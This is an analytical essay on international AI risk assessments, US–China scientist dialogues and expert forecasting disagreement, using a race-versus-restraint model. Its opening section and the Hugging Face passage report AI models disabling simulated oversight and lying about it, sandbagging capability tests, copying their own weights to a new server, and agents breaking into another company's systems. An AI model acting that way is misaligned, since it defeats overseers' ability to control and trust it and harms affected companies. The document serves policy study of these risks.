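The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning risks from the most capable systems. Its section on loss of control begins with behaviour that researchers have observed, mostly in laboratories. When told to achieve a goal "at all costs", models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Some models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after learning that high scores would restrict their deployment. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to a new server.

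These experiments show early forms of the necessary abilities. In most cases, the models failed in basic ways or researchers detected what they were doing. The models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and they lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to tell whether such behaviour would lead to a loss of control as systems improve.

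The reports say that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it "sufficiently likely" to deserve attention because the consequences could be so severe. This wording fits a very wide range of beliefs, so a government can accept it in full without changing its own estimate. A 1% chance of human extinction would deserve attention, and so would a 30% chance, but in the worked example 1% leads to a race while 30% makes mutual restraint possible.

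The section on loss of control also leaves the severity open. Some experts take seriously outcomes as bad as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, but the section gives no weights to the milder and worse cases. The edition contains forecasts of AI capabilities and four OECD scenarios for progress to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, but neither the executive summary nor the loss-of-control section gives a probability of catastrophe.

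In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It remains hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still holds novices back. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such abilities.

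### What the UN panel adds

The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has a much wider scope than the Safety Report, including health, farming, jobs, languages and children's rights. It gives loss of control only a few paragraphs, but in stronger language. The panel says the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also says the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give systems more agency, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage this risk. The panel notes that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which the panel thinks would make loss of control more likely.

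China's state news agency, Xinhua, quotes Bengio's statement on the report in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). He warns that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is a serious warning about the state of the science, but it is compatible with any probability of such harm above zero.

The panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. On economics, it contrasts a conservative estimate that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years with a full-automation scenario in which output grows roughly tenfold, and it adds the median from a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters. It gives no such range for loss of control and does not mention the experts who consider it implausible. Its examples of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions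 include productivity, jobs and the malicious use of biology, but not loss of control.

The members express "broad consensus", but none is expected to endorse every point, so an outsider can't tell whether the Chinese and American members agree with the passages on catastrophe or just didn't object strongly enough to keep them out.

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on an incident from that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio lists three risk factors: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. These closely match the Safety Report's three conditions for loss of control, and he stresses that they had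 come together outside a laboratory. The panel concludes that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accept that a detailed study of the breach is useful but reject the panel's framing. They see the breach as a failure of corporate oversight, for which legal liability is a tested remedy, and think the panel has turned it into a technical mystery. The panel partly agrees, calling neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson. But it is more worried that today's training may produce agents that pursue their own aims and hide what they do.

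A government that blames one company's carelessness for what happened at Hugging Face can decide that its own laboratories are better run and may race safely. But if the fault lies in training methods that every leading developer uses, racing is dangerous whoever does it. Two governments could therefore agree on every detail of what happened and still draw different conclusions about restraint, because they explain it differently.

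### What rivals could share

An assessment could give rival governments the same vocabulary, facts, probabilities or policy conclusions. The assurance game depends most directly on probabilities, which neither body provides.

| Product | Safety Report, 2026 edition | UN panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Defines loss of control and three conditions for it | Uses similar conditions but a broader definition |
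| Facts | Detailed, up to late 2025 | Wide-ranging, up to mid-2026, civilian uses only |
| Probability of catastrophe | None in its section on loss of control | None |
| Policy conclusions | No specific recommendations | No prescriptions, but favours international coordination |

The shared vocabulary is useful, but "loss of control" has two definitions. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The UN brief applies it whenever people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Hugging Face breach arguably met the UN brief's definition for a while, but it did not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition because people ended it. Two governments that say they fear loss of control may therefore have different events in mind.

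Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's definition of AI as systems that perceive, learn and act. He traces earlier versions through OECD and EU texts and argues that successive revisions have removed the people who design AI from the definition. If he is right, governments that adopt the common vocabulary also adopt a view about who is responsible for AI.

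The assessments are best at supplying facts. The UN report covers test results and experiments, and it also describes the competing countries. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. These figures matter for restraint because, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the size of a state's lead affects how much it must trust its rival.

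The factual record has two large gaps, however. Developers know far more about their systems than anyone else, and the UN panel notes that government experts mostly see the test data that companies choose to share. The panel's founding resolution also excludes military AI, so the panel gives two governments racing partly for military advantage no shared account of what that advantage might be or how military use could lead to disaster.

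Even a published probability of catastrophe might not be the one governments need, because the decision to restrain depends on how much danger racing adds. A government therefore also has to know how much risk would remain if both sides held back. The worked example sets this remaining risk to zero. If instead racing carries a 10% risk and mutual restraint carries a risk of r, the payoff from mutual restraint falls from 0.6 to 0.6 − 5.6r, while a lone racer still gets 0.40. Restraint is then stable only if r is at most about 3.6%. A government could not work out which game it was in from an assessment that put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% without giving separate risks for racing and restraint.

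Both bodies connect competition with danger. Bengio and colleagues describe how strategic pressure and the hope of a lasting advantage shape decisions about where to deploy AI, and how deployers may face pressure to cut back on safeguards. But neither body estimates how much a race between states would increase the risk, or how much harm a catastrophe would cause. Scientists could estimate deaths or economic losses, but not how heavily each government would weigh them.

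Rival states might be able to cooperate without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. In a foreword to the Safety Report, India's technology minister mentions "if-then" commitments, in which developers promise certain safeguards if a model reaches a specified dangerous capability. Two states could similarly agree to stop if a system proved able to copy itself and evade shutdown, even if one thought this would happen soon and the other thought it never would. A common vocabulary and common test results would make such an agreement much easier to reach.

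Setting the threshold would still be difficult. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to say at what point the chance of models undermining control would be high enough to justify mandatory measures, partly because capabilities may interact in ways researchers do not understand. When a system reached the threshold, each state would also have to prefer stopping to racing. By then it would be closer to what it was racing for, so the agreement would only have postponed the question of how large the risk is.

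Both bodies have mandates that bar them from prescribing policy, and both comply. The UN panel goes somewhat further than the Safety Report, suggesting that rapid international action on shared standards could reduce risks by avoiding a "race to the bottom" between companies and countries. That is a case for coordination, and a government could support common standards without slowing AI development at all.

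### The evidence dilemma

The two bodies give similar reasons for the uncertainty. AI systems change within months, but evidence of harm accumulates slowly because people have to use a system widely, something has to go wrong, and researchers have to study it. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting evidence dilemma, in which governments can err by acting too early or too late. The UN panel uses the same term but puts more emphasis on the danger of waiting, warning that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence exists.

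Loss of control is an extreme case, since the clearest evidence for it would be the event itself. We would expect to have seen no catastrophe so far whether AI is safe or will become dangerous only at a level of capability that nobody has reached. A year without a catastrophe should therefore reassure a worried government very little.

Evidence from laboratories is available sooner, but it may not raise a sceptic's estimate much. Take governments A and B from the earlier example, which put the risk at 10% and 3%. Suppose both think a report's findings are twice as likely if racing would end in catastrophe as if it would not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then doubles the odds each government assigns to catastrophe. A's estimate rises to about 18% and B's to 5.8%. B has taken the report seriously, but its estimate is still below the 6.7%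 threshold, so it would race even if its rival were certain to hold back.

The findings would have to be about 2.8 times as likely in the dangerous case as in the safe one to bring B to 8%. Experts disagree about whether today's experiments are evidence that strong. Someone who expects AI to remain controllable may also expect contrived tests to produce strange behaviour, and so consider the findings almost equally likely in either case. Better experiments could change this, especially if optimists and pessimists predicted different results in advance.

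The dilemma can also widen the disagreement between the two governments. A worried government can argue for early action by citing the Safety Report's warning that waiting could be fatal, while a sceptical one can argue for more research by citing the warning, on the same page, that early measures could fail. Each government knows that the other can do this, so a rival's acceptance of the report is only weak evidence of what it will do.

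The Safety Report's updates and the UN panel's briefs let governments learn about new results without waiting a year, though publishing more often doesn't help where the evidence does not exist yet. The brief on Hugging Face, for example, appeared within months of the breach.

### How much a second report adds

When two assessments agree, a government might treat the second as confirmation of the first. The strength of that confirmation depends on how independently the authors reached their conclusions. Suppose that each report alone would double the odds that a government assigns to catastrophe. Two fully independent reports would quadruple those odds, raising B's estimate from 3% to 11%, well above the threshold. If the second report merely repeated the first, B's estimate should rise only to 5.8%.

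The two groups overlap considerably. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the panel and were also senior advisers to the Safety Report. The panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for the evidence dilemma, for the main alignment risks and for the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. On these points, governments have one assessment endorsed by a second group, rather than two independent assessments. Both groups also draw on much of the same research, including the same measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete, so an error in those studies would affect both.

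The endorsement still has some value. Most of the panel's 40 members had no prominent role in the Safety Report, and they come from countries with very different interests in AI. If they had found the report's account of the risks unconvincing, they could have pressed for a weaker text. Their text was stronger in places, though their consensus formula doesn't show how many of them wanted it to be.

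Shared funding could also reduce the panel's independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports close links between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. These links give a sceptical government a reason to put less weight on the panel's agreement, though they do not show that any finding is wrong.

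The Hugging Face breach adds more evidence than another review of the same literature could, because it happened after the Safety Report's evidence cut-off and involved real systems belonging to another company. A government that gave little weight to the laboratory experiments could reasonably give more to this incident, depending on whether it blamed OpenAI's precautions or the way developers train AI agents in general.

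## What have American and Chinese scientists agreed on in their dialogues?

At five meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) since 2023, prominent scientists from China and the West have agreed that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that people could lose control of it. Participants sign a joint statement by name, which leaves less doubt about their views than the UN panel's report, where readers can't tell whether the American and Chinese members agree about catastrophe. It is less clear whether the IDAIS meetings brought the scientists to this view, or whether either government shares it.

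Four scientists convened the first meeting. Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, came from Western universities. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang work at Tsinghua University. Yao won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, takes no money from AI companies, according to the web page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

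### From extinction to cyberattacks

The group first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains its statement in English and Chinese. The 19 signatories saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether" and believed that AI might pose an existential risk in the coming decades. They asked governments to register powerful models, monitor large data centres, require independent audits and "rein in reckless competition". They wanted clear red lines, with the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, and said developers should spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

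In Beijing in March 2024, 24 people signed a second statement that spelled out the red lines. They included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They proposed that no AI system should:

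- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross these lines, and countries would have to pass an international audit of their rules before they could sell into global markets. A state could respect some of the lines without slowing down much. For instance, a laboratory that uses AI to build its next model stays within the first line as long as people approve and assist the work.

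The 32 signatories in Venice that September included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and a researcher from Anthropic. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they dropped the word "existential" but warned of "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" that could arrive at any time. They called for states to agree on emergency plans in advance. Before deploying a model above a set capability threshold, a developer would have to present a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists the system is safe. They also wanted research into ways for states to check each other's claims, which matters for restraint because it concerns trust as well as the danger.

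The Venice group asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition on development of AI capabilities". This makes cooperation easier to accept, but it does nothing to limit that competition. The group did want a regime that would prevent the development of potentially catastrophic models, but only "in the longer term".

The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about AI systems that deceive people. Its 32 signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, notes in its newsletter *Special Edition* (2025) that earlier statements had described the risks as largely in the future. The signatories also called for safety assurance from developers, red lines that outsiders could verify,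 and research on systems that are safe by design.

The subject changed in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a news item from the institute that Zhang founded, includes both language versions of the statement. The signatories mainly warned about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They expected such people to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate prevention. They recommended testing models before release, delaying the release of dangerous ones, and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They mentioned loss of control once, near the end, among the risks still ahead.

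| Meeting | Main danger | When |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Existential risk from misuse and loss of control | "in the coming decades" |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "catastrophic or even existential risks" | "within our lifetimes" |
| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophe for all of humanity | "at any time" |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people and escapes control | Early signs "today" |
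| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors | Cyberattacks "within the next year" |

The dates in the statements have moved closer, while the main danger they describe has become smaller. The signatories may have been responding to evidence, since by 2026 AI systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system. They may also have chosen a danger that both governments could easily oppose. The London statement supports the case for restraint less than the earlier ones did, because a government can keep its most capable models away from terrorists and still build them as fast as it can.

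The two language versions also differ in places. The English text from Oxford describes AI that "may" pose an existential risk, while the Chinese text describes AI that will pose one. The English text from London says "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These are probably translation errors, but officials in Washington and Beijing who read the statements in their own languages are reading slightly different claims.

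### Agreeing on what to study

A larger group has agreed on research priorities. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by its hosts. They divided the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. Both the 2025 document and its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, have a separate entry for ways of assessing the risk of losing control.

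The scientists agreed on research questions, which researchers can do even if they disagree about how likely a loss of control is. Rivals give up little by endorsing such a list, since nobody has to slow down to do the research. The benefit would come later, if both governments trusted the resulting tests enough to base an "if-then" agreement on them.

### What the security experts say they learned

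Foreign-policy experts began talking before the scientists did. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of talks since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

Several participants described the talks in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start them, had worried the two countries were building up military AI without any channel for explaining their intentions. He hoped norms would form between the two leading powers and then spread, as he thinks they did with nuclear weapons.

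The teams found early on that they lacked shared definitions of basic AI terms, so they wrote a glossary and published it in August 2024. Dong Ting, who joined the Chinese team in 2023, said that everyone agreed on the need to manage risks but kept facing the question of what the risks were. Some turned out to be familiar cybersecurity problems that AI had made worse.

Xiao Qian, who has taken part in the dialogues since they began, believes the experts built understanding and trust among themselves, but said that tension between their countries had made progress difficult and somewhat limited. In 2026 she wrote that many experts on both sides "share similar concerns", and that their discussions covered loss of control as well as cyber and biological threats.

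In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman of the American team described a dialogue that rests on mutual interest between governments that don't trust each other. He was struck to hear "out of Beijing" that the technology was moving too fast for the government to keep up. His colleague Ryan Hass added that some rounds seem to achieve nothing, while others bring sudden progress.

Other Track II talks cover related subjects. Former officials, academics and people from industry met in Beijing in October 2025 for the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy. The meeting produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

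*Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes an American visit in April 2026 that concentrated on loss of control. The three researchers spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing, where they spoke at two public forums and met privately with researchers, officials and people from industry. Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, a former White House cybersecurity official, presented a method borrowed from intelligence work, in which analysts list the early signs of a loss of control and watch for them. Mark Beall made a philosophical case for restraint from Western and Confucian traditions, and Karson Elmgren explained technical ways to oversee complex systems.

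The three concluded that there was a basis for structured talks between the two countries. But their account mostly describes what they told their hosts, with little about how the hosts responded. Private meetings often require such discretion, but it means readers can't judge how far the Chinese side shared their concern.

### How a dialogue could reach a government

These talks matter for restraint only if they affect the people who decide. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, call such events a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI, though Heide has an interest in the answer because he runs the Safe AI Forum. Influence could travel in three steps:

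1. People who advise officials take part.
2. Participants brief officials after the meeting.
3. Governments use the dialogue's ideas or terms in their own talks.

The participants include people with access to each government. Fu Ying signed three of the first four IDAIS statements and chaired the Tsinghua centre when it began its talks with Brookings. Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy before he led the American delegation. Two signatories in Shanghai work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute that advises on policy, evaluates AI safety and helps set standards.

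Chinese scientists' concern about AI has also led to a new institution. Carnegie Endowment (2025) research traces the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, back to a small group of worried scientists in the late 2010s. Leading figures from China's AI community then joined international forums and contributed to international publications on these concerns. At an event in July 2025, a Chinese official confirmed that the government supported the association, and the association released safety commitments from Chinese companies. The commitments mention risks in "frontier fields", but Concordia AI found no definition of those risks.

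Scientists have briefed officials after at least two IDAIS meetings. After the Beijing talks, they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Participants also met senior officials after the Shanghai dialogue.

Around the same time, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. The official summaries mention balancing development with safety but don't specify which dangers the two sides discussed. An official can welcome a statement without raising his estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe or passing the concern on to anyone who could slow development.

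On the public evidence, IDAIS has also reached the Chinese government more directly than the American one. In Venice, the scientists presented their statement to a group of policymakers, but the organisers don't say whether any were American.

Senior Chinese officials also hear from scientists outside the dialogues. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, isn't among the IDAIS signatories. That July, he warned publicly that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". It isn't clear whether he had told the Politburo the same thing.

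The best-known idea to reach official talks is that people should keep control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had agreed on this principle before Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed it in November 2024. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation pays for the dialogue, traced the leaders' agreement to the glossary published three months earlier. Kahl said only that the group was proud of the endorsement. The United States had already adopted the principle in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the dialogue can at most have made it easier for the two leaders to state it together.

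A participant in a round of talks in Thailand gave the experts more credit, suggesting to DefenseScoop (2024) that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the results of the leaders' 2023 summit without Track II work. This is a guess about what would otherwise have happened, and a participant has some reason to think well of the work.

The evidence on red lines is similar. The World Economic Forum (2025) refers to the Beijing statement in its proposal for red lines. Researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, and in July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework that sets red lines and covers self-replication, deception and AI research beyond human control. The laboratory then tested 18 models for signs of crossing those lines. This work goes further than a declaration, but the framework resembles those of developers elsewhere,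 so the idea may have come from those developers rather than the dialogues.

None of these cases shows a government slowing AI development because of an agreement between American and Chinese scientists. The nuclear principle restricts how states use AI, and neither country had to give up any AI capability to accept it.

### Did the meetings create the agreement?

Organisers of a dialogue about extreme risks naturally invite people who think the risks are worth discussing. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI scientists and the organisers need 15 who are worried. They could find 15 whether 50 or 500 of the 1,000 were worried, and the joint statement might be the same in both cases. An official therefore can't use the statement to estimate how common the concern is among the country's AI scientists.

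The participants' histories suggest that the agreement partly reflects who took part. Senior Chinese scientists had already signed a global statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, five months before the Oxford meeting. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* quotes Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, on the "remarkable agreement" in Beijing, but Ord had published a book on existential risk four years earlier. Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed at least one previous statement, according to the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The organisers' accounts don't give anyone's estimate of the risk before and after a meeting, which would be better evidence of whether the meetings changed minds.

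Some people whose agreement would matter a lot are missing from the signatories. Staff from Zhipu AI, ByteDance and Anthropic have signed, but no signatory from 2023 to 2025 lists an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The security dialogues have a different bias. According to an article in China-US Focus, most participants in Track II talks on AI have come from foreign policy and the military, and the shortage of technical experts can narrow the discussion to geopolitics and national security. So people who already worry about AI may dominate the scientists' talks, while people who know little about how it works may dominate the security talks.

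Supporters of the dialogues can reply that even if the scientists already agreed, officials may not have known it. An American official might assume that China sees AI catastrophe as a Western preoccupation. When a former Chinese vice foreign minister and staff of a state-affiliated institute sign a warning about it, that official learns little about the technology but has reason to doubt the assumption, because they probably wouldn't have signed if Beijing strongly objected.

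The earlier worked example illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose the American government puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, so it must be 69% confident of Chinese restraint before it holds back. Suppose it also thinks there is an even chance that Beijing takes the danger seriously, and expects Beijing to hold back if it does and not otherwise. If experts close to the Chinese state are twice as likely to sign a warning when Beijing takes the danger seriously as when it doesn't, their signatures raise American confidence in Chinese restraint from 50% to 67%, just below the 69% it needs. If they are three times as likely, confidence rises to 75%, which is enough.

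Beijing learns much less about Washington from the American signatures. A Berkeley professor can sign whatever she likes, and nobody on the IDAIS lists for 2023 to 2025 reports holding a US government post. Former officials such as Kahl are closer to power, but Edelman sees governments' "total deniability" about the results as an advantage of Track II talks. This deniability makes it easier for experts to explore ideas, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence of what either government believes.

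## Do experts who exchange evidence about AI risk come to agree?

Most of the scientists at the IDAIS meetings probably shared a view of the danger before they met. It is harder to bring together people who disagree, give them evidence and time, and see whether their estimates converge. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tried this twice with AI risk, and the estimates hardly moved. A report seems unlikely to have more success with governments, because they have national interests to defend and the participants did not.

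### A theorem that predicts agreement

A famous theorem gives a reason to expect experts to agree. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, meaning the probability they assign before seeing any evidence, and their current estimates are common knowledge, then those estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence.

Aumann's example is a coin of unknown bias. Two people think every bias equally likely, and each sees one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, they may give more weight to their own tosses, and agreement takes more rounds of exchanging estimates. Governments similarly don't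 know how much evidence other governments have, because they keep much of it secret.

According to Aumann, if two people trust each other and tell each other their estimates, those estimates become common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* adds that they must also have common knowledge of each other's rationality, and calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. Aumann also had doubts, observing that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily" about probabilities, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic bias.

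Two honest people can still disagree after reading the same report because they started with different priors, as governments A and B did when the same evidence doubled both their odds. People who start out in agreement can also end up disagreeing if they interpret the evidence differently. Suppose two people both think there is a 5% chance that racing would end in catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 19. They read about an experiment in which AI models disabled simulated oversight. One thinks this result is four times as likely if racing would end in catastrophe as if it would not, so her odds rise to 4 to 19 and her estimate to 17%. The other thinks contrived tests produce odd behaviour whether or not the danger is real, so he stays at 5%.

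Neither person has made an arithmetic error, but their estimates are now on opposite sides of the 6.7% threshold above which restraint can be stable in the worked example. Comparing estimates won't help if each thinks the other has misread the experiment. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to them because it requires a shared prior, which includes how likely each piece of evidence would be in a safe world and in a dangerous one. They agreed only on the initial probability that the world is dangerous.

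### Two attempts at persuasion

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts on risks to humanity and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of deliberation and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

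*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" in a forecasting tournament. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. One reason, Scott Alexander suggested in *The Extinction Tournament* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI before and had to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions.

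The institute tested that explanation in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. For eight weeks, participants read background material, debated online and held regular one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's views. They received hourly pay for up to ten hours a week.

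The question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even after two months, the most worried sceptic gave a lower risk estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six members of the concerned group lowered theirs, but three of them cited the growing political response to AI after the release of GPT-4 rather than anything the sceptics had told them.

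Rosenberg and colleagues chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so the result is weak evidence of how an ordinary group of experts would behave. But it does show that a well-run discussion can leave an entrenched disagreement almost intact. This also happens outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

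### Why the estimates stayed apart

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main reason the groups disagreed. At the end of the project, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group did.

The two groups also did not disagree mainly about what would happen in the next few years. They looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their estimates of the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between their estimates.

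Most of that 5% would come from the concerned participants lowering their estimates if no such abilities appeared. If they did appear, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but remain well below 6.7%. A government that reasoned like the median sceptic would still prefer to race, even if it had signed an "if-then" agreement based on such a test.

The groups were much closer on what might happen over the next thousand years. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The median concerned participant put the chance of at least one of these within a millennium at 40%, and the median sceptic put it at 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace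 humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

For outcomes in this wider set before 2100, the medians were 35% and 7.6%, both above the threshold. There would therefore be more common ground in an assessment of severe harm in general than in one of extinction. But some of these outcomes are less bad than extinction, and a government that was less concerned about them would have a higher threshold.

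The two groups' different dates reflected different habits of reasoning. Sceptics tended to think that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group tended to think that many things must go right for it to survive. As an illustration, if extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 25% chance, its probability is 0.1%. If survival requires five independent successes, each with a 95% chance, the probability of extinction is 23%. Each step sounds reasonable in both versions, yet the results are far apart and close to the two groups' actual medians. The sceptics also put little trust in long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group thought past cases were a poor guide to something so new.

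Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. The concerned participants said they would be much less worried if several well-known AI safety researchers halved their estimates, but the median sceptic would not have changed their estimate in response. The sceptics would have found it most informative if superforecasters became worried. An assessment written entirely by safety researchers might therefore do little to persuade officials who think like superforecasters, even if the researchers all agreed.

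AI researchers more widely may disagree partly because some are unfamiliar with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. This could be because learning about the subject makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to learn about it. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration read about the subject and stayed sceptical, which favours the second explanation, at least for people like them.

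With priors this far apart, evidence would have to be very strong. If both groups interpreted each new finding in the same way, the findings would have to be about 59 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one to move the median sceptic from 0.12% to the 6.7% threshold. Six fully independent reports, each doubling the odds, would be enough. But the same evidence would raise the median concerned participant from 20% to 94%.

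### Whether opinions move as AI advances

Events might produce agreement even though discussion did not. The Forecasting Research Institute checked forecasts on 38 of the tournament's short-term questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%.

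The experts did better on AI, but this doesn't show that their higher estimates of the risk are right. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy did not correlate with their views on long-term dangers, so a government can't settle the dispute by checking who has been right so far.

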